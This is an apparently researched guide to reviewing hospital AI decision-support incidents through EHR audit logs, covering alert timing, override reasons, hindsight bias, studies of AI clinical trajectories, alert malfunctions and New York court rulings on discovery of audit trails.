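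Summaries of "active time" from EHR vendors need particular caution. Rule and colleagues explain that Epic stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke, while Cerner allows gaps of up to 45 seconds. Researchers working from raw logs have used limits ranging from 30 seconds to five minutes. In the invented case, the 26 seconds between the dismissal and the laboratory screen would count as inactive under Epic's rule and active under Cerner's. The physician could have been reading the chart during those seconds, whichever rule was applied. In 17 of the articles, the researchers warned that their measures might underestimate EHR use, for instance because people read without clicking.

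A usage analytics platform's figures differed from the recorded times by 9% to 60% even in ten scripted runs that staff at a Canadian psychiatric hospital carried out in a test EHR. A reviewer should therefore work from the raw entries and treat any vendor's total as a rough guide.

### Whether recorded override reasons are accurate

Research on override reasons mostly examines whether dismissing the alert was medically justified, and less often whether the recorded reason was the physician's actual reason.

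*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 drug alerts. The researchers reviewed charts for a sample of 600 overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate. This proportion ranged from 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings. An override is therefore poor evidence of carelessness until the reviewer knows what kind of alert was overridden and how often alerts of that kind are wrong.

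*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* shows how such judgments are made. It concerns warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. A researcher extracted information from the chart for 300 overrides, starting from the date of each alert, and an attending physician then reviewed every case. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.93. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

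κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.93 means that the two reviewers agreed in 96.5% of cases, assuming they would have agreed in half by chance. This agreement is excellent, but it shows only that they applied the criteria to each chart in the same way. They could agree that a prescription was safe without knowing why the prescriber had dismissed the warning. Two-thirds of the sample also came from prescribers who often overrode warnings, so the results would not represent prescribers in general.

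Reviewers have even less evidence if the software never asks physicians for a reason. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes how a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts. The system did not collect reasons, so the researchers included a "nondecidable" category for responses that the panel could not judge from the chart. Hospital reviewers should use the same category.

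It also helps to judge the alert separately from the response, as *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* did at two Saudi hospitals. A physician who dismisses an alert that should not have fired has usually done the right thing, even if the recorded reason makes no sense.

These studies concern drug alerts, for which reviewers can write fairly clear criteria. For example, a patient who has taken penicillin safely many times probably doesn't need an allergy warning. Reviewers have no such rule for a machine-learning alert that warns of general deterioration. They have to decide whether the physician's assessment of the patient was reasonable, and a three-word preset reason is of little help with that.

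A reviewer can decide how much weight to give a preset reason by checking how physicians usually use the list. If "already being treated" is the first option and accounts for 85% of overrides on the ward, including many for patients with no treatment on record, the physician probably chose it because it was the quickest way to close the window. If physicians use all the options and their choices usually match the chart, the reason deserves more weight. Free text is generally better evidence, because a physician is unlikely to type "discussed with ICU, fluids running" by accident.

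### "Ignored" alerts in Ho Chi Minh City

In the tetanus pilot in Vietnam, "ignored" meant only that nobody had interacted with the alert. A reader would naturally take the word to mean that a doctor had seen the alert and decided to do nothing.

The system sent its alerts to a study clinician, and Noori and colleagues explain that the staff providing routine care were unaware of them. The doctors treating the patients therefore could not have ignored the alerts, yet one of the paper's figure captions attributes the ignored alerts to "the bedside clinician". Someone investigating a death using only that figure could blame a doctor for disregarding a warning that went to someone else.

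Noori and colleagues analyzed responses only between 06:00 and 16:00, when study clinicians were available to answer. Without this restriction, an alert at midnight would have counted as ignored even though nobody was on duty to respond. The model assigned a probability of at least 90% to 39.8% of night alerts, compared with 14.6% of daytime alerts. A count covering all hours could therefore have made clinicians appear to disregard the most urgent warnings.

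The pilot also produced much better evidence, because clinicians noted at the time what they thought of the patient and the model for 1,105 of the 3,406 records. They wrote, for example, that the alert reflected real worsening or that they could not explain it. In one patient, they dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the illness reached its most severe grade. The comments show that someone considered those alerts and disagreed or was unsure, which the word "ignored" would not show.

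### The Cigna timings

A joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum has already used timings as evidence against physicians at an American health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the test or treatment was not matched to the diagnosis on Cigna's list, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

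Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 cited the 1.2 seconds to argue that no doctor had properly reviewed their claims. Cigna replied that the software only matched codes, did not use AI, and ran after patients had received treatment.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Nobody could open and read 300,000 patient files in that time, so the average is very strong evidence that the doctors did not usually open and read them. It is weaker evidence about any single claim, because a doctor could have spent ten minutes on one difficult case and almost no time on hundreds of others. It also doesn't show that a particular denial was wrong, since a careful reader might have reached the same decision.

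The four seconds in the invented case are much weaker evidence. An insurer's doctor normally knows the patient only from the file, so the time spent with the file open limits how much they could have considered. A hospital physician may have examined the patient ten minutes earlier or heard about the lactate result from a nurse, and so could have done nearly all of their thinking before the alert appeared.

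Four seconds limits how much of the alert the physician could have read. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, or 16 words in four seconds. That is enough for a short warning with a score, but not for a paragraph explaining which inputs had raised the score. If the explanation contained the one fact that mattered, such as a lactate result the physician had not yet seen, the timing suggests they missed it there, though they could still have found it on the laboratory screen 26 seconds later.

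Long response times are also poor evidence of how carefully a physician considered an alert. A dismissal after four minutes could mean the physician thought hard about the alert or went to answer the phone. It is more useful to compare a response time with the same physician's other response times. If they close every alert in about four seconds, including those they then act on, a four-second dismissal reveals very little.

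### Agreement with the AI and reliance on it

If the physician had accepted the alert and ordered antibiotics, the log would show that the physician agreed with the model, but the physician might have ordered them anyway. Reliance means that the advice changed what the physician did, or at least how sure they were. To detect it, a reviewer needs to know what the physician would have done without the advice.

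Researchers can estimate how alerts affect care across a group of patients by comparing what happens with and without them. In Bern, lactate tests became more common after BEACON's alarms, but the MedLog records covered only patients in the arm of the trial where physicians received the alerts. Noori and colleagues compared the hours after an alarm with other times in the same patient's stay, when the patient was probably less ill. A better comparison would use moments when the model computed an alarm but the hospital did not show it. The trial could allow this because it alternates between periods with and without alerts. The result would be an average effect, so a reviewer would still not know whether a particular alert had influenced the physician who received it.

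In Ho Chi Minh City, the treating staff did not know about the alerts, so they must have recognized severe tetanus on their own, even when the model had flagged it first.

For a single decision, the most direct solution is to record the physician's judgment before showing the model's output. Psychologists who study advice use a simple measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

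If a physician first puts the risk of sepsis at 30%, the model gives 70%, and the physician settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5 because the physician moved halfway toward the model's estimate. If the physician's first estimate was already 70%, the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because the advice gave the physician no reason to move. Without a record of the first estimate, a final answer of 70% could reflect complete reliance on the model or none.

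The same reasoning applies to decisions to treat:

| Judgment before the advice | AI's advice | Final decision | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Treat | Treat | They agreed; reliance unknown |
| Treat | Treat | Treat | The physician would probably have treated anyway |
| Do not treat | Treat | Treat | The advice probably changed the decision, unless new information arrived |
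| Do not treat | Treat | Do not treat | The physician kept to their own view |

Recording the physician's opinion before showing the AI's output is most practical for image reading, because the software can hide its marks until the radiologist has saved a first opinion. The same could work for a risk score that a physician chooses to open. However, this takes time, and busy physicians may enter anything to unlock the result. They may also become reluctant to change an opinion once they have recorded it, so the record could affect the decision it is meant to document.

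Asking physicians to record their judgment before they see the model's output doesn't work for an alert that interrupts them, because the alert itself reveals that output. The reviewer has to rely on what the physician did beforehand, such as ordering a lactate test. A hospital could also ask physicians to record how concerned they are about each patient at the start of a shift, although that judgment might be six hours old when the alert appears.

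Reliance is hardest to detect when the model raises no alarm. A physician who is used to good alerts may check a patient less often if none appears. The log will then contain low scores and no response, just as it would if the physician had never thought about the model.

### Notes drafted by AI scribes

A signed note used to be reasonable evidence of the physician's own words. Many American hospitals now use ambient documentation software, also called AI scribes, so a program may have written the sentence "sepsis considered at 03:10".

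The note's statement that the physician was considering sepsis could have originated in several ways. The physician may have told a nurse at the bedside, "I'm worried this is sepsis," and the scribe software may have summarized the remark correctly. The physician may have dictated it at 06:20, recalling what they had thought three hours earlier. Or the software may have found the order for cultures in the chart and inferred the physician's concern from it. In that last case, the note doesn't corroborate the order, and a reviewer who counted them as two pieces of evidence would be wrong.

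To distinguish these possibilities, the reviewer needs the recording or transcript, the software's original draft, and the physician's edits, all with times. If the physician added the sentence, it is their own statement, though possibly a late one. If it was in the draft and the physician left it alone, the signature shows that they accepted it, perhaps without noticing it. The times can also show that the physician did not read the whole draft, for example if they signed 600 words eight seconds after the draft first appeared.

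Hospitals and vendors often delete the audio soon after the note is signed, to protect patients' privacy and save space. But the recording can be the best evidence of what a physician thought before anyone knew the outcome. A remark recorded at 03:12 would help answer the question about sepsis far more than a note signed at 06:30. A hospital that deletes audio after a few days could keep it longer for patients who deteriorate unexpectedly during that time. It could also keep the original draft for as long as the note, since text takes up almost no space.

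### Questions to outside chatbots

During the unexplained 23 minutes, the physician could have typed the patient's symptoms into a chatbot on their own phone, and the EHR would have no record of it. If the phone was on the hospital's Wi-Fi, the network log might show a connection to the chatbot company at 03:15, but encryption would normally hide the question and the answer. If the phone used mobile data, the hospital would have no record of the exchange at all.

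The exchange may still exist in the physician's account or on the company's servers. The reviewer should ask the physician early on whether they consulted any outside tool, because users can delete conversations and some services delete them automatically. An export with the full text and times is much better than a screenshot, which can leave out the earlier messages that shaped the answer.

Even a complete export has to be compared with the chart, because the chatbot had only what the physician typed. If the physician wrote that the patient had a fever and low blood pressure but did not mention the lactate result, reassuring advice may have been a reasonable answer to an incomplete question. The omission also suggests that the physician either hadn't noticed the result or didn't think it important, which is better evidence of their reasoning than anything in the audit log. It isn't conclusive,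 since people also leave things out when they type on a phone in the middle of the night.

A hospital can reduce this gap by offering an approved chatbot that stores questions and answers with the patient's record. It can also ask physicians to add a line to the note when an outside answer affects their treatment. Both measures will miss some cases, because physicians may prefer the tool they already know, and they may not realize that an answer influenced them or be willing to write it down. A ban could make the records worse, because physicians who used a chatbot anyway would have a reason not to mention it.

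## Turning logs into findings in a hospital review

The committee reviewing the invented case now has a timeline from a blood draw at 01:50 to a note signed at 06:30. It still has to decide what failed, if anything did, and whether the same failure could harm someone else.

### Classing the failure

Most failures of AI decision support belong to one of six classes, which call for different remedies.

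| Class | What the committee asks | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late data | Did the model have the values that the hospital had? | The laboratory reported the lactate at 02:40, but the 02:45 run did not include it |
| Model error | Was the score reasonable for the data the model had? | 0.41 without the lactate and 0.68 with it; no obvious fault |
| Threshold | Would another threshold have raised an alert in time, without too many extra alerts? | A threshold of 0.40 would have raised one by 02:45 |
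| Display | Did the alert promptly reach someone who could act on it? | It waited seven minutes until someone opened the chart |
| Response | Did the physician act reasonably on what they knew? | Dismissal within four seconds, cultures 24 minutes after the alert appeared |
| Care that no alert would have changed | Would an earlier alert have led to different treatment, and would that have helped? | Probably not, if the patient had been on antibiotics since 02:15 |

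More than one class can apply, so it helps to work out how long each step took. The order for cultures came 101 minutes after the blood draw. The laboratory took 50 of those minutes, and the result took another 12 to reach the model's table. The model next ran 8 minutes later, and someone opened the chart 7 minutes after that. Only the last 24 minutes are attributable to the physician. A committee that started its timeline at the alert would miss the 50 minutes in the laboratory.

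Shortening one step doesn't always make an alert appear sooner. If the lactate had reached the model's table in four minutes instead of 12, the 02:45 run would have included it and probably produced the alert 15 minutes sooner. But the software showed the alert only when someone opened the chart, so it might still not have appeared until 03:07. The committee can check the audit log to see whether anyone opened the chart between 02:45 and 03:00. If nobody did, the late data made no difference that night, although the hospital should still fix the delay.

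A low score before a bad outcome does not prove a model error. If a model correctly gives 200 patients a 5% risk each, about ten of them will deteriorate. The committee has stronger evidence of an error if it finds a specific fault, such as a weight in pounds that the model read as kilograms, or a pattern across many patients.

A low enough threshold would catch almost any missed patient, so the committee also has to count the extra alerts it would have produced. If the ward's stored scores show that a threshold of 0.40 would have tripled the number of alerts, the committee has little reason to call 0.60 a mistake.

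Committees can easily forget to ask whether any alert would have changed the patient's care. If whoever ordered the lactate test was already worried, an alert would have added little. The committee can't determine from logs alone whether earlier antibiotics would have saved the patient, because that is a medical judgment. If the records don't support any of the six classes, the committee should call the cause undetermined instead of choosing the class that fits best.

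### How knowing the outcome changes reviewers' judgments

The committee knows that the patient came to harm, which the physician did not know at 03:07. This knowledge can lead to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result, and hindsight bias, which is believing, once the result is known, that it was easier to predict than it was.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured both in 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. Each participant read four short cases and rated the care. The researchers randomly varied only whether a case ended well, ended badly or had no stated outcome. The table shows how many physicians considered the care adequate.

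| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In a fourth case, about a headache, the care was excellent and the outcome made no significant difference. The bias therefore seems to matter most when the care is open to criticism, as it usually is in cases that reach a committee.

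Committees rarely consider that a good outcome can make poor care look adequate. In the chest pain case, the care was poor, but 8% of physicians called it adequate when they did not know the outcome, and 24% did when told the patient had recovered. A hospital that reviews only harmed patients will judge some physicians too harshly and overlook poor care that happened to end well.

Knowing the outcome also made it seem more predictable. Physicians who did not know how the abdominal pain case ended put the risk of a bad outcome at 14.9% on average, while those who knew it had ended badly put it at 32.4%. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings. However, only one participant had served with a medical disciplinary committee, so the study doesn't show how trained reviewers would do with a full chart.

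Reflection doesn't seem to remove outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors in six written cases. In every case the trainee failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one version the first diagnosis happened to be right and the patient recovered, and in the other it was wrong. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not, and the usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6. The grades did not change significantly when the supervisors graded the trainees again after writing feedback.

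About 97% of the points in that feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning, not the outcome. A committee's written reasons could likewise look like a fair assessment of the physician's thinking even if the outcome had influenced the verdict, and a careful reader of the report would not be able to detect the bias.

A better safeguard is to withhold the outcome for as long as possible. Someone who does not vote can prepare the file and stop it at 03:07, with the alert on the screen. Before any discussion, each member writes down what a competent physician might do next, then receives the events up to 03:31 and rates the actual response. The law often shields these documents from lawsuits. Members may still guess that the patient came to harm, because reviews usually follow harm. Mixing in cases that ended well would make guessing harder.

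### Rating each step on the evidence available then

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced ClinTraj, a procedure that applies this idea to AI systems. They used 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the MIMIC-IV database and 108 teaching cases from a public collection called ASCENT. They divided each case into checkpoints, generally one for each day or stage with new results. At each checkpoint, an AI system received only the evidence released so far and recommended tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

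The researchers withheld the treating clinicians' assessments and plans from the systems, which could have given away the answer. If they were unsure when a fact became known, they released it on the latest plausible day, so that any timing error would delay information rather than leak it early. A committee judging a physician could apply the same rule if it is unsure when a result arrived.

A language model scored every decision for clinical validity, from unacceptable to acceptable, and for potential harm, from none to severe. The two scores can differ, since an unjustified blood test may be bad practice but carry little risk. Three clinicians independently scored each decision in a sample of 300 complete cases on the same scales, and a senior physician settled wide disagreements. Chen and colleagues then used the clinicians' scores to correct the overall figures.

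The table covers only runs in which the AI system reached an acceptable final diagnosis. "Potentially harmful" means that following the recommendation could have caused moderate or severe harm.

| Cases | Runs with a potentially harmful decision on the way | Runs with an unacceptable decision on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

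GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese hospital's cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have passed all of them. The most common fault in that hospital's cases, at 42.0%, was omitting an urgent action. Omitted actions don't appear in the log, so reviewers have to ask at each step what should have been done.

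These figures do not measure injuries, because nobody treated a patient on the systems' advice. They also have wide margins of error, and the 55.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 67%.

The procedure does not fully solve the problem of hindsight. The raters knew the final diagnosis, because it helped them recognize risks that the AI had missed. The language model's instructions therefore included four rules:

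- Judge each decision on the evidence available at that checkpoint.
- Accept any alternative that a clinician could defend.
- Do not penalize a missed diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Rate harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient.

These are good rules for a committee too, but the Dutch experiments give reason to doubt that instructions can replace withholding the outcome. Daily checkpoints are also too coarse for the invented case, where a committee judging a response at 03:07 needs checkpoints minutes apart. ClinTraj places the checkpoint after the day's results, so a system could use an evening result for a decision the real physician had to make in the morning.

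In a pilot, ten clinicians judged whether the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, and they disagreed considerably (multi-rater kappa = 0.16). A committee should therefore record its members' individual ratings as well as the final one. The language model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, so a hospital shouldn't leave assessments of harm to a language model.

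Chen and colleagues also tested what happened after someone caught an error. The system fixed the error 24.8% of the time when they only told it to reconsider, and 73.6% of the time when they explained the problem and the right action. But a new and unrelated potentially harmful decision followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of the explained cases, compared with 19.7% of the reconsider-only cases. When a physician has corrected a chatbot and received a better answer, the reviewer should still read the later answers in the log.

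### Comparing the case with similar ones

Even a fair reading of one case doesn't show whether anything in it was unusual. England has a system that alerts hospitals to unexpectedly high death rates. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* found that hospitals reported a possible link between poor care and patients' outcomes for 25% of the alerts that the regulator pursued. The study could not determine whether hospitals without alerts had the same problems, because nobody had examined them in the same way. An alert can lead staff to search for faults, and they will find some in almost any set of charts.

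In the invented case, the committee could pull the records of 40 other patients on the ward whose first alert came at night, under the same model version and threshold. It should select patients because they had an alert, regardless of what happened to them later. If physicians dismissed 34 of the 40 alerts within five seconds, the four-second dismissal was normal for the ward. The committee should then examine the alert itself, since so many physicians thought it wasn't worth reading.

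The committee needs a comparison with colleagues to judge whether the physician stood out. It also needs a clinical standard to judge whether the care was good enough, because a common response can still be a bad one. If colleagues usually took an hour to order cultures, the physician who ordered them in 24 minutes was faster than most, but the whole ward may be too slow.

### What only many cases revealed in Bern and New York

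Some faults become visible only when reviewers look at many cases together. Clinicians in the Bern intensive care unit complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and Noori and colleagues used the log to check. The first hour had 16.5% of the alarms, compared with about 1% if alarms had come at a steady rate over an average stay. Patients who later suffered organ failure had about the same alarm rate in that hour as those who stayed stable, so these early alarms did little to identify who was in danger.

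Part of the concentration may come from BEACON's silencing rule, which holds back further alarms after the first. Either way, someone reviewing one patient would have found an alarm 20 minutes after admission and judged it right or wrong. They would have had no reason to suggest withholding that hour's alarms, which the hospital later did. Noori and colleagues do not report whether the change improved care.

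More dangerously, BEACON's average predicted risk for patients who were about to deteriorate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their laboratory results aged. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that clinicians were worried, so when nobody ordered a test, the score fell even if the patient was getting worse. Patients who go a day without a test may also look healthier in other ways, so the age of the results may not explain the whole drop.

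BEACON's developers anticipated this effect and tested for it, but found only a minor one. Their test excluded moments when the lactate or blood pressure measurement was missing, which is when the problem appears. A reviewer looking at a single case would probably have missed it too. The version and inputs would have been correct, and a score of 0.01 would have seemed reasonable for a patient with no alarming values, so the reviewer might even have decided that the physician was right to feel reassured. Reviewers should therefore check the age of each input as well as its value.

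The third finding in Bern was that lactate testing rose from 60% to 74% after alarms, though this does not prove that the alarms caused the extra tests. After adjusting for the time since the last test, Noori and colleagues estimated that a test was 1.84 times as likely at any given moment after an alarm, with a plausible range of 1.29 to 2.62.

In one patient's timeline, an alarm at 03:00 and a lactate test at 03:20 look like cause and effect. Clinicians are prone to this kind of inference. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 2024) found that patients and clinicians were more willing to continue a dubious treatment if symptoms improved slightly after it began, although the improvement could have been a coincidence. In the Bern figures, even if the alarms caused the entire increase, 60 of every 74 tests would have happened without them, so a reviewer who credited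 the alarm each time would be wrong in about four cases out of five.

BEACON also ranked women's risk of circulatory failure less accurately than men's, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.87. A reviewer could not have detected this difference from one woman's falsely low score. But patterns across many records can also be false. When Noori and colleagues tracked the gap between the sexes over 18-day periods, it briefly crossed their warning line in February 2026 and then shrank, a spike they attribute to small numbers of patients. A hospital that checks dozens of subgroups every month should expect some false warnings and wait to see whether a gap persists.

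The New York hospitals' model predicts missed appointments, so its errors are mostly administrative, but they show why finding some faults requires many records. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% miss their appointments. Across 2,122 records of evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7%, or about 673, would be missed, but 58.5%, or about 1,241, were missed.

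No single appointment could have revealed this error, because a patient with a predicted 31.7% risk of missing an appointment can miss it without contradicting the prediction. The overall average would not have revealed it either, because evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records and the error changed the average by about 0.02 percentage points. At other times of day, the model overestimated absences by 5 to 13 percentage points.

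The model's evening errors may come from the type of clinic rather than the hour. Women's health appointments made up 42.2% of evening visits and 5.9% of the rest, and the model may be poor at predicting attendance at those clinics. Comparing its accuracy on daytime and evening women's health appointments would help separate the two explanations. A hospital can run the same kind of check on a sepsis score by comparing predicted and actual cases on each ward and shift.

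### What a missing entry can mean

If the alert log in the invented case had contained no alert, there would be four possible explanations, and the committee would reach a different finding for each.

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | Where to look for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No alert was due | The stored score was below the threshold | Data, model or threshold, if there was one |
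| The hospital suppressed the alert | The score was high enough, but a silencing rule or a trial setting applied | The hospital's settings |
| The alert failed | The score was high enough, no rule held the alert back, and other patients' alerts may be missing too | Software or the connections between systems |
| The alert appeared, but the software did not log it | An order from within the alert, a screen recording or a remark in the note | The log itself |

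Failed alerts are common enough that a committee should always consider them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) concluded that malfunctions were widespread and often long-lasting, and that alerts that stopped firing were particularly hard to detect. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai et al., 2018) describes 68 cases collected from 14 American sites. In 33 of them an alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Users had reported 37 of the 68. People complain far more about alerts they see than about alerts they never receive, so the collection probably understates the share of alerts that fail to fire.

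At one hospital, an outside service that checked scan orders lost its connection to the EHR for four days. No alerts appeared and nobody complained. The hospital discovered the failure only because automated monitoring detected a drop from over 1,000 alerts a day to zero. Someone reviewing a single unnecessary scan from those four days would have found no alert in the log and could easily have concluded that the scan had met the criteria.

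Counting works less well for rare alerts. If alerts occur independently at a steady average rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in t days is:

P(no alerts) = e^(−rt)

An alert that fires twice a day on average has about a 0.03% chance of going four days without firing, so a gap that long almost certainly means a fault. The chance is 56% if the alert averages once a week, which makes the same gap little evidence of a fault. Many of the most important alerts, such as those for dangerous but unusual drug reactions, fire rarely.

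A count can also look normal when an alert fails for only some patients. One medical center had an alert that reminded physicians to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the pharmacy added it to the drug list but nobody added it to the alert's rule. Physicians continued to receive reminders for other brands. An analyst noticed the problem only when prescriptions for an older brand suddenly fell. If a patient on Equetro had been harmed, a reviewer who looked only at that patient's case might have blamed the physician for missing a test, without realizing that the alert didn't cover Equetro.

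Wright and colleagues also found problems through physicians' comments. An alert in one emergency department recommended insulin, and users often dismissed it with remarks such as "Patient already received insulin." The rule had failed to detect some earlier doses. One such comment looks like an ordinary override, but a series of them shows that the alert was wrong.

These cases are at least eight years old and involve rule-based alerts, so their numbers don't indicate how often today's AI tools fail. But the causes still exist. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine more cases, including some in which alerts failed to fire when they should have. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflows and software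 among the causes, and notes that similar patterns tend to occur across organizations.

Machine-learning models add another difficulty because they can fail without leaving a gap in the log. If a laboratory changes its code for lactate, a rule that depends on the old code may stop firing, while a model may treat the lactate as missing and keep producing scores. In Bern, scores fell as laboratory values aged, so a broken connection to the laboratory could make patients across a ward appear to be improving. The log would be complete, and every score would match its inputs. To find the fault, someone would have to notice that lactate was missing for every patient.

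A hospital can make missing entries easier to interpret by regularly running a fictitious patient through the live system, with values that should always trigger the alert. If the fictitious patient's alert is also missing around 03:00, the alert or its logging probably failed. If that alert was logged, the reviewer can look for a reason specific to the real patient, such as a silencing rule. Some organizations that Wright and colleagues studied prohibited testing in the live system, so they could not easily tell whether their alerts worked.

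## Obtaining the logs in a malpractice case

A review committee can usually get the hospital's own records by asking the IT department. A patient who sues has to get them through discovery, the stage in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The patient's lawyer sends a written request, the hospital may object, and a judge decides whether the hospital must comply. Recent rulings in New York and Illinois concern requests for EHR audit logs, which courts call "audit trails". None of these rulings concerns an AI system's inference records, but a request for those would fall under the same discovery rules and probably meet the same objections.

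### When New York judges order an audit log

New York law requires the parties to disclose whatever is "material and necessary" to a case, and judges differ on when an audit log qualifies. *Wong v Kaley* (2025), decided by the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial court, is one of the stricter rulings. A patient's chart recorded that her doctors had advised her to consider radiation for a meningioma, a tumor in the membranes around the brain. She and her co-plaintiff did not remember this advice, so they questioned the chart and asked for its audit log.

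Judge John Kelley refused the plaintiffs' request for the log for the time being. He required them to show "beyond mere conjecture" that it held relevant information they couldn't get elsewhere, such as from the chart or from depositions (sworn questioning before trial). A plaintiff who wants the log before the depositions must show in good faith that pages are missing or that someone altered the record. Failing to remember a conversation was not enough. He told the plaintiffs to question the defendants first, then spend up to three hours questioning someone who managed the hospital's record system. They could ask for the log again if the answers did not explain the discrepancies.

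This test is hard on patients because the log is often the only evidence that someone changed a chart. The IT deposition partly makes up for this, since the patient's lawyer can ask whether a disputed note has earlier versions.

An appeals court, the Appellate Division, Second Department, had been more generous in *Vargas v. Lee* (2019). Jose Vargas had foot surgery on May 1, 2012, and later lost his leg below the knee. He wanted the audit log for the 17 days starting with the operation. The hospital had told him his records were complete when they were not. It later handed over more than 1,400 pages and argued that the log would only duplicate them.

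The court ordered the hospital to produce the log. As quoted in New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff's Medical Records*, the court reasoned that the log was likely to provide or lead to information about the patient's care, and would help the lawyers check that the records were complete and unaltered. The hospital then had to show that the request was improper, and failed. This reasoning suits AI cases because a patient may want to know when a physician opened the laboratory results without accusing anyone of tampering.

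The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court that covers Manhattan has held that the *Vargas* decision only applied settled principles, and Kelley followed that view. The plaintiff in *Vargas* had also already proved that the hospital had withheld records. Eight months after refusing the log in Wong's case, Kelley ordered one in *Banker v Scherl* (2025), also in the Supreme Court, New York County. The plaintiffs in that case had pointed to specific gaps, inconsistent dates, and a scan report that described the male patient as a woman.

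Other judges on the same court, the Supreme Court, New York County, have required less justification. In *Laitmon vs. Amsterdam Nursing Home Corporation* (2025), the judge granted access to the logs because they would confirm whether the record was complete, a reason that would apply in almost any case. *De La Rosa v New York & Presbyt. Hosp* (2026) involved a patient who left the hospital without permission and killed himself. His widow and a doctor gave conflicting testimony about whether the hospital knew of his suicidal history. The judge ordered audit logs for 37 days of his hospital stays because they could show when staff entered the psychiatric consultations and whether anyone changed the record after his death. She rejected the hospital's objection that the request was a "fishing expedition".

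A court that has refused a request for audit logs may grant it after depositions. In *Harms v Lewis* (2026), decided by the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, the plaintiff lost her first attempt to get the logs, partly because the defendants' representatives had sworn that the logs were no longer available. When her lawyers questioned them, some contradicted their sworn statements and turned out not to fully understand how the organization retained its logs. She asked again, and in April 2026 the appeals court upheld an order for the logs, the retention policies and witnesses who knew the subject. Before swearing that a log is gone, a hospital should have someone who understands its storage systems look for it.

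Physicians can also be hurt when the plaintiff must question them before getting the log. They may testify from memory about clicks made two years earlier, and an honest mistake about the time of an order can look like a lie once the log arrives. The physician's lawyer should therefore try to obtain the log before the deposition, though this is not always possible.

### Peck v Chung: a physician who could not get her own logs

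In *Peck v Chung* (2026), from the Supreme Court, New York County, Robert Peck and his co-plaintiff sued Dr. Susie Chung and others for malpractice. Chung kept her charts in software from CureMD. Kelley, who also heard this case, at first ordered only depositions. Nine days later, in April 2025, he changed the order to require Chung to produce the audit log and related data. The plaintiffs agreed to pay the reasonable costs.

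Chung's lawyers delivered three PDF files on May 30: an 86-page extract from the audit log, a 32-page log of her notes, and a 192-page "audit trail database" that apparently consisted of computer code or random characters. The plaintiffs complained that timestamps were missing or replaced by "NULL". In August, Chung testified that she had made no substantive changes to the chart and had corrected only typos and dates.

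The plaintiffs' expert, Saira Pasha, alleged that a paralegal at the law firm, not CureMD, had created the files. The log for the whole chart listed 153 updates and two new diagnoses between June 1 and June 16, 2023, but the log for the notes omitted them. According to CureMD's documentation, a user could unsign a note, edit it and sign it again, yet the logs showed no such steps. Pasha concluded that the omissions "cannot be accidental".

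The defense denied altering anything. One of Chung's lawyers said the firm had forwarded exactly what CureMD sent, saved as PDFs in the usual way. The paralegal explained that CureMD had sent two spreadsheets and a compressed archive. She had no program that could open the archive, so she converted all three files to PDF.

Her explanation could account for the 192 unreadable pages, because the raw contents of a compressed file look like random characters. It does not explain the missing timestamps, unless they were lost in the conversion or were already missing from CureMD's spreadsheets, as the lawyer suggested. The 153 updates are also ambiguous, since a log of changes to notes might properly leave out a change to the medication list. The judge did not find that anyone had tampered with the records. Comparing the PDFs with the original files would be the obvious way to test both accounts.

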